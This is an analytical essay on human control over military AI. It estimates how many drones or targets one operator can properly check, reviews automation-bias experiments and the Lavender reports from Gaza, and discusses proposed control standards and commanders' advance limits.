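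These comparisons are weak because only three people used each display, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. The evidence that unnoticed problems caused long delays is stronger. The formula without waiting times assumes that an operator attends to every machine as soon as it needs help, but these operators often did not, even with four drones.

### Ten reviewers and a thousand targets

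People who review proposed targets on a screen face a similar problem. Suppose ten reviewers each work eight hours. If software proposes 1,000 targets that day and one person reviews each, they can spend nearly five minutes on each target. If it proposes 10,000, they have about 29 seconds for each, or about 20 seconds if they are busy reviewing only 70 percent of the time.

Restoring the original review time would take 100 reviewers. If a proper check takes four minutes, the ten reviewers can complete 1,200 a day, and the commander must delay the other 8,800 targets, drop them or attack them without a proper check. Delaying or dropping them loses military opportunities, while attacking them unchecked shifts the risk to whoever is at the target. The commander may order staff to process the whole list every day without ever mentioning that choice.

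The average review time can make the situation look worse than it is, because some targets need less time than others. If reviewers can dismiss 8,000 of the 10,000 in five seconds each, they have 124 seconds for each of the remaining 2,000. This triage helps if the cases that look easy really are easy. But software that proposes ten times as many targets leaves less time to review each one, and it may be searching areas with fewer military objects. A larger share of its alarms will then be false, as the calculation with 1,000 vehicles showed, so reviewers would have more reason to doubt each target.

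If a cell of 20 people met the US Army's goal for Maven, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which falls between the two illustrative workloads. Whether that is enough time depends on what the reviewer has to find out. Confirming that a tank is still where it was an hour ago takes less time than establishing who lives in a house.

### Too much to do and too little

Too much work and too little both harm judgement. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so other problems queue, and that after each switch the operator has to work out afresh what is going on. The number of machines also matters by itself. *From One to Many* (2024), an experiment with robot swarms, found that people rated the task as harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions, and that their emotional arousal also rose.

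A person with too little to do loses alertness. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises it, is that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. The machine handles the routine cases, and the person must handle the ones its designers did not foresee, which are usually the hardest.

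The person must also notice when such a case arises. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it (quoted in *Ironies of automation*, 2020, a commentary on her paper). The Patriot crews whose long passive watches Hawley criticised were supposed to do this for entire shifts.

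Taking over is difficult even for someone who is alert. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry lacks that feel and acts on minimal information. The operator of 21 drones faces the same problem every 15 seconds, with a different drone each time.

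One person can suffer from both overload and boredom in a single shift, although the two may seem to call for opposite remedies (fewer machines or more). For example, little may happen for hours before ten drones report contact with the enemy within a minute. The average workload for that shift would look moderate. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the idle lapses grew longer in the busier session, which suggests that operators can miss problems when they are overwhelmed as well as when they are bored.

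### One commander and a hundred robots

The most ambitious public test of supervision came from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its final trial was held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in the title of their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, which reports the results of one of the two teams.

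The swarm combined up to 139 small drones, up to 44 wheeled robots, and simulated vehicles. A commander in a virtual-reality headset saw a three-dimensional model of the town and issued "tactics", such as an order to survey a building. The software then chose suitable vehicles, and each planned its own route. If vehicles blocked one another, they first tried to clear the blockage themselves.

The study had two participants, both of whom had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. The researchers collected data during 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. An algorithm turned these readings into a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and a score of 25 or less counted as underload.

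Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 percent) showed overload and none showed underload. The overload share rose to 16 percent during a 35-minute period on 16 November, when the team launched as many swarm vehicles as it could for visiting dignitaries. Later in the same shift, the commander was overloaded for 3 minutes and 35 seconds without a break while trying to work out how many vehicles were still active.

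The longest spell in the trial, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to restart the mission with 30 simulated vehicles. The size of the swarm had little to do with it. Fan-out calculations usually assume working equipment, but operators may have the most difficulty when equipment fails.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the low overall figure, which IEEE Spectrum reported as 3 percent of the time. The commanders knew the system far better than a soldier would after a few weeks of training. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. The noise meter broke down repeatedly. But stress seems to have raised some workload scores by raising heart and breathing rates, which would have made the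 work look harder.

The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. During the visitors' 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 different physical vehicles, and the count reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones. Other team members changed batteries, acted as safety spotters and walked among the drones to "revive" those that had been hit, so running the swarm took many more people than the commander alone.

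The targets matter more than any of this for control over force. Enemies, civilians and explosives were represented by printed tags that the robots' cameras could easily read. A robot read a tag's number, looked up its meaning and responded accordingly, so the commander did not have to decide from a blurred image whether someone was a fighter or a farmer. Adams and colleagues provide good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm, but their trial could not show how well that person would judge targets for a hundred robots.

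Much of the swarm's high ratio comes from giving orders to groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another system for offensive swarms, explains that commanding many robots at once greatly reduces the interaction time per robot and so raises fan-out. On 16 November the commander prepared one tactic for nearly sixty vehicles. If such an order took 15 seconds to give, the commander would spend about a quarter of a second per vehicle.

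A quarter of a second is enough for a search of empty buildings, because the commander doesn't need to think about each vehicle. An order for sixty vehicles to attack would need more thought. Whether one order could satisfy Roff and Moyes's standard depends on how much counts as one attack. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a drone fleet but cannot intervene in real time. The OFFSET commanders could intervene by stopping or recalling vehicles, but the radio needed a line of sight, so some vehicles were periodically out of contact.

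### How many machines per person

Other studies give much lower ratios. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, developed a way to measure directly how many robots one person can supervise. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that their users reached a plateau at about eight simulated robots in a search task, with diminishing returns beyond that. For remote robots in a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of only 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not.

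*FleetScape* (2026) used the formula to choose fleet sizes for a study of inspection drones. In pilot tests, a drone needed its operator about once every 263 seconds, for take-off, a new route, or manual control after a collision warning or loss of satellite navigation. Manual control took 38 seconds, including 5 to understand the situation. If every interaction had taken that long, one person could have managed about seven drones. The study used fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

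| Study | Machines per person | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| *Plan or not* | 1.66 to 2.30, calculated | Guided a search-and-rescue robot |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 4, tested | Supervised simulated armed drones and changed their plans |
| Olsen and Wood | About 8, measured plateau | Gave goals to simulated search robots |
| *FleetScape* | 5, 10 and 15, chosen for testing | Launched, rerouted and sometimes flew inspection drones |
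| Adams and colleagues | About 100, partly simulated | Gave orders to groups of vehicles |

The rows show no trend over time. The ratio is higher when the person gives orders to groups than when each machine needs separate attention, so a claim that operators now control a hundred drones instead of four may mostly reflect a change in the operator's task.

None of these ratios comes from combat. Data from the war in Ukraine could provide more realistic ones, but the data would need to include the number of drones per crew, how often the crew intervened, whether it approved each target and how many drones it lost because nobody was watching. The same software would probably support fewer drones per person at the front than on a test range. Crandall and colleagues expect neglect time to fall as surroundings become more complicated, and jamming, smoke and enemy fire all complicate them.

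### When operators keep the time they save

Automation can reduce the work per machine. In *Plan or not*, letting the robot plan cut its share of the operator's time from about 60 percent to 43 percent. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators using the two more automated displays took less time to deal with a problem once they had noticed it. If an armed force added such software and changed nothing else, its operators would have more time to think.

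Robotics researchers have often wanted operators to spend that time managing more robots or tasks, and Crandall and colleagues ask what better use there could be for it. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* describes a military effort to reduce staffing from several operators per drone to one operator for several drones. Civilian firms have the same incentive. Adams says in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that deploying delivery drones at scale makes business sense but will require a single person to be responsible for them.

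Using the time saved to supervise more machines can make each one perform slightly worse. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots that pushed objects out of the way to reach a target. Guiding four at once reduced the maximum human time for 20 tasks from 100 minutes to 25, but planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded less often. That trade-off is well worth making in a warehouse. With weapons, the people harmed by the extra failures may not be the ones who benefit from the time saved.

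Operators are most likely to keep the time that automation saves them when something other than their attention limits the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich describe task saturation, in which extra robots have nothing useful to do. If there are only two targets, a third robot adds little, so better software makes the operator's job easier. A shortage of drones or munitions, or a rule that fixes the number of machines per person, can have the same effect. Operators are likely to lose the saved time when machines and targets are plentiful but trained people are scarce, the same conditions that make automation attractive.

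Extra staff can also protect the time for checking targets, if they share the work well. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) tested 28 participants with eight real robots and concluded that strict specialisation may not be the best arrangement. Some overlap between operators' responsibilities can offer flexibility and increase their sense of mutual trust. But having two people check the same target takes twice the staff time, and a force that automates to save staff may be unwilling to provide it.

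Even when operators keep the time that better software saves, they may not use it to check anything. In the illustrative case, an operator who stays with five drones after the software improves, and still spends 15 seconds on each request, is busy only 24 percent of the time. The operator passively watches for the rest, a task people are poorly suited to. The saved time improves control only if the operator uses it to examine what the drones have done and question what they propose, as in the table row with 75 seconds for each request.

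## When human approval stops being a check

An operator with enough time to question a machine's proposals may still approve them all. Requiring an operator to approve each attack protects people near the target only if the operator would refuse a wrong proposal. We can therefore define the value of approval as the share of the machine's errors that the operator catches, which is *c* in the earlier formula for overrule rates.

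If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of the errors lets 40 wrong targets through, and one who catches 10 percent lets 90 through. In both cases the procedure is the same and the records show that a person reviewed every target.

A high catch rate alone doesn't prove good judgement. A reviewer who decides by coin toss catches half the errors but also rejects half the correct proposals. Reviewers improve on chance only if they reject a larger share of wrong proposals than of right ones. An armed force could measure both rates by adding known-wrong proposals to the queue, provided reviewers can't tell them from the real ones.

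### How the catch rate falls

To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the proposal, find evidence that it is wrong, and be willing to reject it. The catch rate is the product of three shares:

*c* = *x* × *v* × *w*

Here *x* is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer examines properly, *v* is the share of those in which the available evidence reveals the error, and *w* is the share of revealed errors that the reviewer rejects. If the values are 80, 80 and 95 percent, the reviewer catches 61 percent of the errors. If they fall to 40, 40 and 60 percent, the catch rate falls to about 10 percent, although the reviewer still examines many proposals and rejects some. Giving this reviewer enough time to examine 80 percent of the wrong proposals properly would raise the catch rate to only 19 percent. These figures are illustrative too.

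Time pressure and workload mainly reduce *x*. Opacity reduces *v*, because a label without reasons gives the reviewer little to check. Automation bias can reduce *x* even when reviewers have plenty of time, because people who expect the machine to be right stop looking.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) explains this tendency with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that people build the best story they can from the information they have and treat missing information as if it did not exist. A reviewer can see the name on a target list, but has to search for reasons it should not be there. People also tend to stay close to the first answer they encounter, which here is the machine's. Psychologists established these effects in other settings, so they are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of how targeting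 staff behave.

An operator's willingness to reject a recommendation depends partly on who gets the blame. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the software has to answer for it personally, whereas one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the software. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research in which people blame harmful action more than harmful inaction. That should make a reviewer hesitate before approving a strike. Which influence is stronger probably depends on a unit's habits, because a reviewer has to explain a refusal when everyone approves most targets.

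Better software can also lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an improved program makes 20 errors instead of 100, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 60 to 10 percent. Only 18 wrong targets get through instead of 40, so people near the targets are safer. But the reviewer now prevents 2 errors instead of 60, which means human control has shrunk. A forecast that human control will shrink therefore doesn't imply that more people will be harmed.

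### Experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports an experiment on advice in a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their own answer or change it.

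Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. But the 16 percent figure rests on few people, since only 25 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

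Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who had got every practice round right changed 18 percent of their answers after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got none right. People changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This modest increase could come from the hidden features of the aircraft as much as from the shorter time.

The advice was right in about half the cases, so whether people changed their answers at the right times is a better sign of good judgement than how often they changed them. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. Experience with AI seems to have helped them judge when to follow the advice.

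*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. The researchers showed 135 people a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, either in the room or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

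Participants' first choices were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 percent of their choices, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8 percent. When it agreed, they kept their choice 98.8 percent of the time.

The catch rate can be estimated from these totals. When the robot disagreed, participants must have abandoned about 53 percent of their correct first choices and 72 percent of their wrong ones. When it agreed with a wrong choice, they almost never changed it. Altogether, they caught about 34 percent of the robot's errors and rejected about 9 percent of its correct answers, a gap of 25 percentage points. If they had kept all their first choices, they would have caught 72 percent of its errors and rejected 28 percent of its correct answers, a gap of 44 points.

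The participants may have had good reason to defer. They didn't know that the robot was guessing, and it is sensible for someone who is unsure to defer to an adviser who seems more reliable. On a scale from 0 to 100, their initial confidence averaged 49 for the choices they reversed after the robot disagreed and 66 for those they kept. They also had only their memory to consult. The experiment therefore shows how readily unsure people defer to a machine, but not whether they would do so when evidence on the screen contradicted it. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce military target identification.

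Their second experiment, which had 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, compared virtual robots that varied in how human they looked. Participants again reversed most of their choices when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

### Experiments with military cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Among trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

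Even so, the cadets caught far fewer than 92 percent of the AI's errors. Some had already chosen the same wrong answer, and when they kept it, they left the error uncorrected without switching answers.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets knew more about AI, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. Civilians hardly responded to that difference. But West Point may attract or select people who are already less easily swayed. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part in 2022, when AI tools were less familiar than in 2025. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, background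 in AI and practice scores. This is evidence against the view that all users defer equally, but only indirect evidence that training works.

Kahn and colleagues also report strong distrust, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They describe these as trials in which the AI had contradicted the participant, but the count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and kept their answer. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds had an AI adviser, which makes 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. If the count does include cadets who agreed, the true rate of distrust could be much lower. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have kept an answer because they were confident in it.

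Too little trust can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite Iran Air 655 as an example. They claim that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the Pentagon found that the system could not determine an aircraft's type.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on a question with no correct answer. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and later recommended protecting civilians. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed their answer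 again after the second recommendation.

The robot was about as influential as the human, which is evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to other people. But every cadet received advice, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. It also can't measure how often cadets catch errors, since no answer was wrong.

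In all these experiments, participants recorded their own judgement before they received the advice, but a reviewer working through a target list sees the machine's answer first. If people do stay close to the first answer they see, the reviewer will probably catch fewer errors than an equally skilled participant. An armed force could hide the machine's label until the reviewer had made a judgement, but it would lose some of the speed for which it bought the software.

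The aircraft task also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A reviewer who assumes a house has no civilians in it because the software flagged none makes an error of omission, and could do so even while correctly confirming that the intended target is a fighter.

Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* cites a warning that applies to both errors, from a 2004 paper by Cummings on decision support when time is short. Cummings argued that automation bias may be harmless in routine tasks, but that in lethal decisions people risk losing their understanding of the situation and the skills they need to overrule a machine because of it. If those skills do fade, an experiment that the cadets finished in a median of 12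 minutes will miss part of the problem.

### Lavender and the evidence from Gaza

Reports on the war in Gaza describe human approval becoming a formality. In 2023 and 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call published investigations into software that the Israeli military used to propose bombing targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Their military sources were anonymous. Amoroso and colleagues summarise both investigations.

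The April 2024 article was about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male, before authorising a bombing. The article also reported that Lavender made what the military regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases, marking people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none.

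The 2023 article described the pressure on the staff who reviewed targets. Sources said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory, said there was no time to examine a target in depth, and felt superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced. These remarks predate the article on Lavender, so they support its account of the targeting staff but do not confirm its 20-second figure.

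Kahn and colleagues dispute the claim that operators had only seconds to decide, calling it "likely incorrect" in a footnote that cites a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept, and thus the military's rules of engagement. Neither their footnote nor the summary by Amoroso and colleagues gives how many recommendations reviewers rejected, or how many of those were wrong, so the catch rate in Gaza is unknown.

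If the source's description is accurate, the check was weak because of what it tested as well as how short it was. Suppose 5 of every 100 people Lavender wrongly marked were women. Checking only the target's sex would catch those 5 errors and miss the 95 men, whether the check took 20 seconds or an hour. A commander who orders such a check therefore largely decides in advance which errors it will miss.

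The reviewers in that case might have had no automation bias. They could have doubted the software and still approved its targets because their orders told them to check only one thing. Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction more generally, placing the fault with senior officers when procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would then do little good. The dispute over Lavender is thus partly about where control failed. On either account, humans decided how much error to tolerate, but a commander who sets a tolerance for thousands of people has not judged any of them individually.

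The 10 percent figure is an error rate for recommendations, not completed strikes, and it depends on how loose a connection to a militant group counts as an error. Amoroso and colleagues call Israel's use of these systems "alleged" but describe the error rate as known, although both claims come from the same reporting.

They infer that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people who were not lawful targets, in breach of the law of war. That inference alone is too broad, because even analysts who were wrong only 1 percent of the time would be virtually certain to make at least one mistake in 1,000 targets. The argument about precautions is stronger because it does not depend on an exact error rate. If commanders could have allowed a proper check and chose speed instead, they failed to take an available precaution.

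### A standard for software that only advises

Amoroso and colleagues use Gaza to argue that decision-support systems need their own standard of control, because the person who decides can appear to be in control without having a realistic chance to disagree. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, similarly warns that a human in the loop may have no real influence on the decision.

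The proposal starts from the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which calls for limits on the duration, area and scale of their use. Software that only advises does harm by giving people false beliefs, so Amoroso and colleagues add requirements for the people who receive the advice. They must be able to:

- assess whether the system has perceived the situation correctly;
- form a considered judgement about its recommendation;
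- estimate what would really happen if they acted on it;
- filter the system's information and advice.

To make this possible, they recommend interfaces that slow down the most serious decisions, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedures. Training also has to counter selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice mainly when it fits existing beliefs or stereotypes. A reviewer with this habit might reject a fair number of proposals and still approve most of the wrong ones about a group they already suspect. Amoroso and colleagues would like these rules in a treaty, or in national military manuals if states cannot agree on one.

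Their second example is nuclear early warning, where the time pressure comes from the attack itself. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and advocates of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that a single false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people would have to verify the system's warning, which might use up the minutes it had saved. If AI raised the alarm three minutes earlier but its warning took four minutes longer to verify, leaders would lose a minute. This is possible, but Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements. Warnings from older systems need verification too, so only the additional checking counts against AI.

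Much of the proposed standard resembles what Article 36 requested in 2013, including information about why an object appears as a target. Its application to software that never fires a weapon is new. The standard's weakness is that an armed force could claim its staff were "in a position to assess" a recommendation without testing them. Requiring staff to catch a set share of planted errors would make the claim harder to fake, although they might be more alert during a test than in the tenth hour of a shift.

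### Moral judgement

Amoroso and colleagues want the person to be a working safeguard against errors, among other things. Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has a deeper objection. She doubts that someone who is part of an AI targeting system can remain a moral agent, meaning a person who can take responsibility for an act and not merely be blamed for it.

In AI-supported targeting, the software selects what the operator sees, presents a short list of options and sets the pace, yet much of the debate, she argues, treats weapons as neutral tools. The US Army's ATLAS programme, for instance, gives a tank crew a list of "objects of interest" from which to choose. The crew makes the choice, but it cannot weigh the people and places left off the list if it never sees them.

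Schwarz draws her conditions for moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. People must see themselves as moral agents, have adequate knowledge, including of the likely consequences, and reach the decision through their own process, free from duress or undue influence. She argues that AI targeting undermines these conditions because people tend to defer to computers, they cannot follow the machine's reasoning, and the system rewards quick action. She adds that people can show mercy or pity even to an enemy, and that calculations of target probabilities leave this out.

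The empirical part of this argument goes too far. Schwarz writes that the difference between human and AI cognition produces outcomes "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions". In the aircraft experiments, most participants kept their own answer, and the cadets rarely abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Holbrook and colleagues found much more deference, but their participants still kept about two in five of their choices when the robot disagreed.

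Schwarz's moral argument doesn't depend on that claim. A reviewer could catch most of the machine's errors about who is a fighter without ever asking whether a particular fighter needs to be killed that day. The reviewer's catch rate would still be high, because it counts only factual mistakes. That would satisfy someone who thinks approval exists to prevent such mistakes, but not someone who shares her view.

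### The comparison with people working alone

One reply to these criticisms is that people make mistakes without AI too. If software selects 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who lets 90 of those errors through looks negligent. But if analysts working alone would have chosen 150 wrong targets out of 1,000, using the software with that reviewer still leads to fewer wrong targets.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example of human control increasing risk. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the right angle for take-off and manual correction makes a crash more likely. They monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft.

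But a catapult launch is an easier case than targeting. Every launch poses the same physical problem, and a failure is obvious within seconds. After a bomb destroys a house, the attacker may never learn whether the man inside was a fighter. Engineers can therefore show that the flight computer outperforms pilots, while an armed force may not know how often its analysts or its software make mistakes.

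Laboratory results provide a baseline for accuracy on laboratory tasks, but they don't show how often trained analysts misidentify targets in war. Holbrook's participants were right 72 percent of the time before they heard from the robot. In the practice rounds of the aircraft task, without time pressure, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the matched civilians 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers.

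The comparison also has to include people and machines working together, because advice changes how people judge. Bode criticises the common military assumption that humans and machines have fixed strengths that planners can simply combine. Across all trials in Holbrook's experiment, including those in which the robot agreed with the participants, their final accuracy was about 63 percent, 9 points lower than they had managed alone. A robot that was usually right would have raised their accuracy, so the result shows the harm done by trusting a bad adviser rather than by AI in general.

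The reply only partly answers Amoroso and colleagues, because it can justify using the software but not a poor review. In the example with 1,000 targets, analysts alone make 150 errors. With the software, 90 errors get through if the reviewer catches 10 percent of them, and 40 get through if the reviewer catches 60 percent. The proposed standard requires the software with the more effective reviewer. An armed force that refuses it has to argue that the time or staff it saves justifies 50 more wrong strikes.

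Error rates can also hide a rise in the number of attacks. Suppose analysts working alone find 100 targets, of which 15 are wrong. Software then proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 10 of the wrong ones and approves the rest. The share of attacked targets that are wrong falls from 15 percent to about 9 percent, but the number of wrong strikes rises from 15 to 90. Error rates also leave out the increase in correct targets hit, from 85 to 900, which may shorten the war or may only add to the destruction.

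Schwarz's argument also needs a human baseline, though it is harder to test against one. Soldiers without AI also act under orders, in a hurry and on poor information, and many would fail the conditions she takes from Fischer and Ravizza. They can feel hatred for an enemy as well as pity. To show that AI has reduced their moral agency, researchers would have to compare similar officers making similar decisions with and without the software. They would need to ask how often the officers considered sparing a lawful target, what they knew about the people nearby, and whether they regarded the decision as their own.

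## Control through earlier orders, limits and design

A critic of the 2021 forecast can accept that operators will decide less at the point of use but deny that people will lose control overall. Engineers choose what a weapon will recognise, testers find out where it works, planners pick targets, and commanders set limits on each mission. If these people decide more as the operator decides less, total human control could stay the same or grow. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes this view, treating human control as all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

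### A pilot who never sees the target

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof gives an example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that expresses her own views. An F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs is to attack a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the recommended weapons and the exact points to hit. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release when a computer suggests the best moment, after which the bomb steers itself.

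The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to request permission in flight. By Article 36's test, someone who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without real awareness, is not in control. Ekelhof notes that one could also argue that the pilot is in control, because the pilot knows what the weapon will do to a known target. She thinks it is more useful to ask how the armed force as a whole controls its critical decisions. Her answer is "distributed control", which is shared by many people, and sometimes technologies, at different stages of targeting. She developed the idea in her doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019).

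Her example shows a weakness in the forecast, since a small role for the operator is poor evidence that humans have lost control. Armed forces reached this division of labour without AI, and few people would call a carefully planned air strike uncontrolled. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a related point from the United States, that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, by approving recommended strikes as a reflex.

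However, in the F-16 case somebody chose the compound and others checked the choice. When an autonomous weapon searches for its own targets, staff approve a category of target and an area, but nobody at any stage chooses the particular object it hits. Spreading control over more people does not help if none of them makes that decision. Bode and Huelss expect autonomous weapons to distribute agency among machines as well as people, with decisive parts probably closed to human reasoning. Whether earlier decisions can make up for this depends on the means people use.

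### Limits on area, time and target type

The simplest limit is not to use the weapon. As Lena Trabucco notes in an article for the Modern War Institute, a commander ultimately decides whether an autonomous weapon is suitable for a particular operation. A commander who uses one might allow it to attack only radars inside a square ten kilometres on each side, and for only twenty minutes. The software then determines which objects in the square count as radars.

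Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, call this "boxed autonomy" and think it is rarely enough by itself. One of their examples is the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli loitering munition, which can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy may drive a mobile radar from an uninhabited place to a street beside a school. The weapon could then hit the radar and kill children without malfunctioning or breaking any of its limits on target type, area and time.

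*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the view of some critics that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by their technical nature, however carefully commanders use them. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon's unreliability should affect how, when and where armed forces use it, but does not support a blanket conclusion about all such weapons. This argument is persuasive for weapons whose failures are well understood. But testing will not find every condition in which a weapon fails, and commanders can't set limits to exclude conditions that nobody has identified.

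### Hold, tight and free

Air defence units also receive general orders called weapons control statuses, which set how sure crews must be before they fire. For example, a crew might be tracking three aircraft it has identified as hostile, five it has identified as friendly and two it has not identified.

| Status | What the crew may fire at | Aircraft it may fire at in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Only what it must in self-defence, or what a specific order names | None, unless one attacks or an order comes |
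| Tight | Aircraft it has identified as hostile | 3 |
| Free | Any aircraft it has not identified as friendly | 5 |

The commander who sets the status decides who is put at risk when an aircraft can't be identified. Under "free", it is the people in the two unidentified aircraft, and one of those aircraft may be an airliner with a broken transponder. The troops below bear the risk under "tight". The crew, or the software in automatic mode, still has to classify each aircraft.

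Weapons control statuses fail when a target is misidentified. An order of "tight" would not have protected the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the computer had labelled it as a hostile missile. Even "hold" might not have protected it, since a crew that believes a missile is homing in on its radar can fire in self-defence.

### Directives written before the mission

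Devitt proposes a much more detailed order for periods when events move too fast for people, or so slowly that their attention drifts. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" before the mission and be responsible for what the machine did under it.

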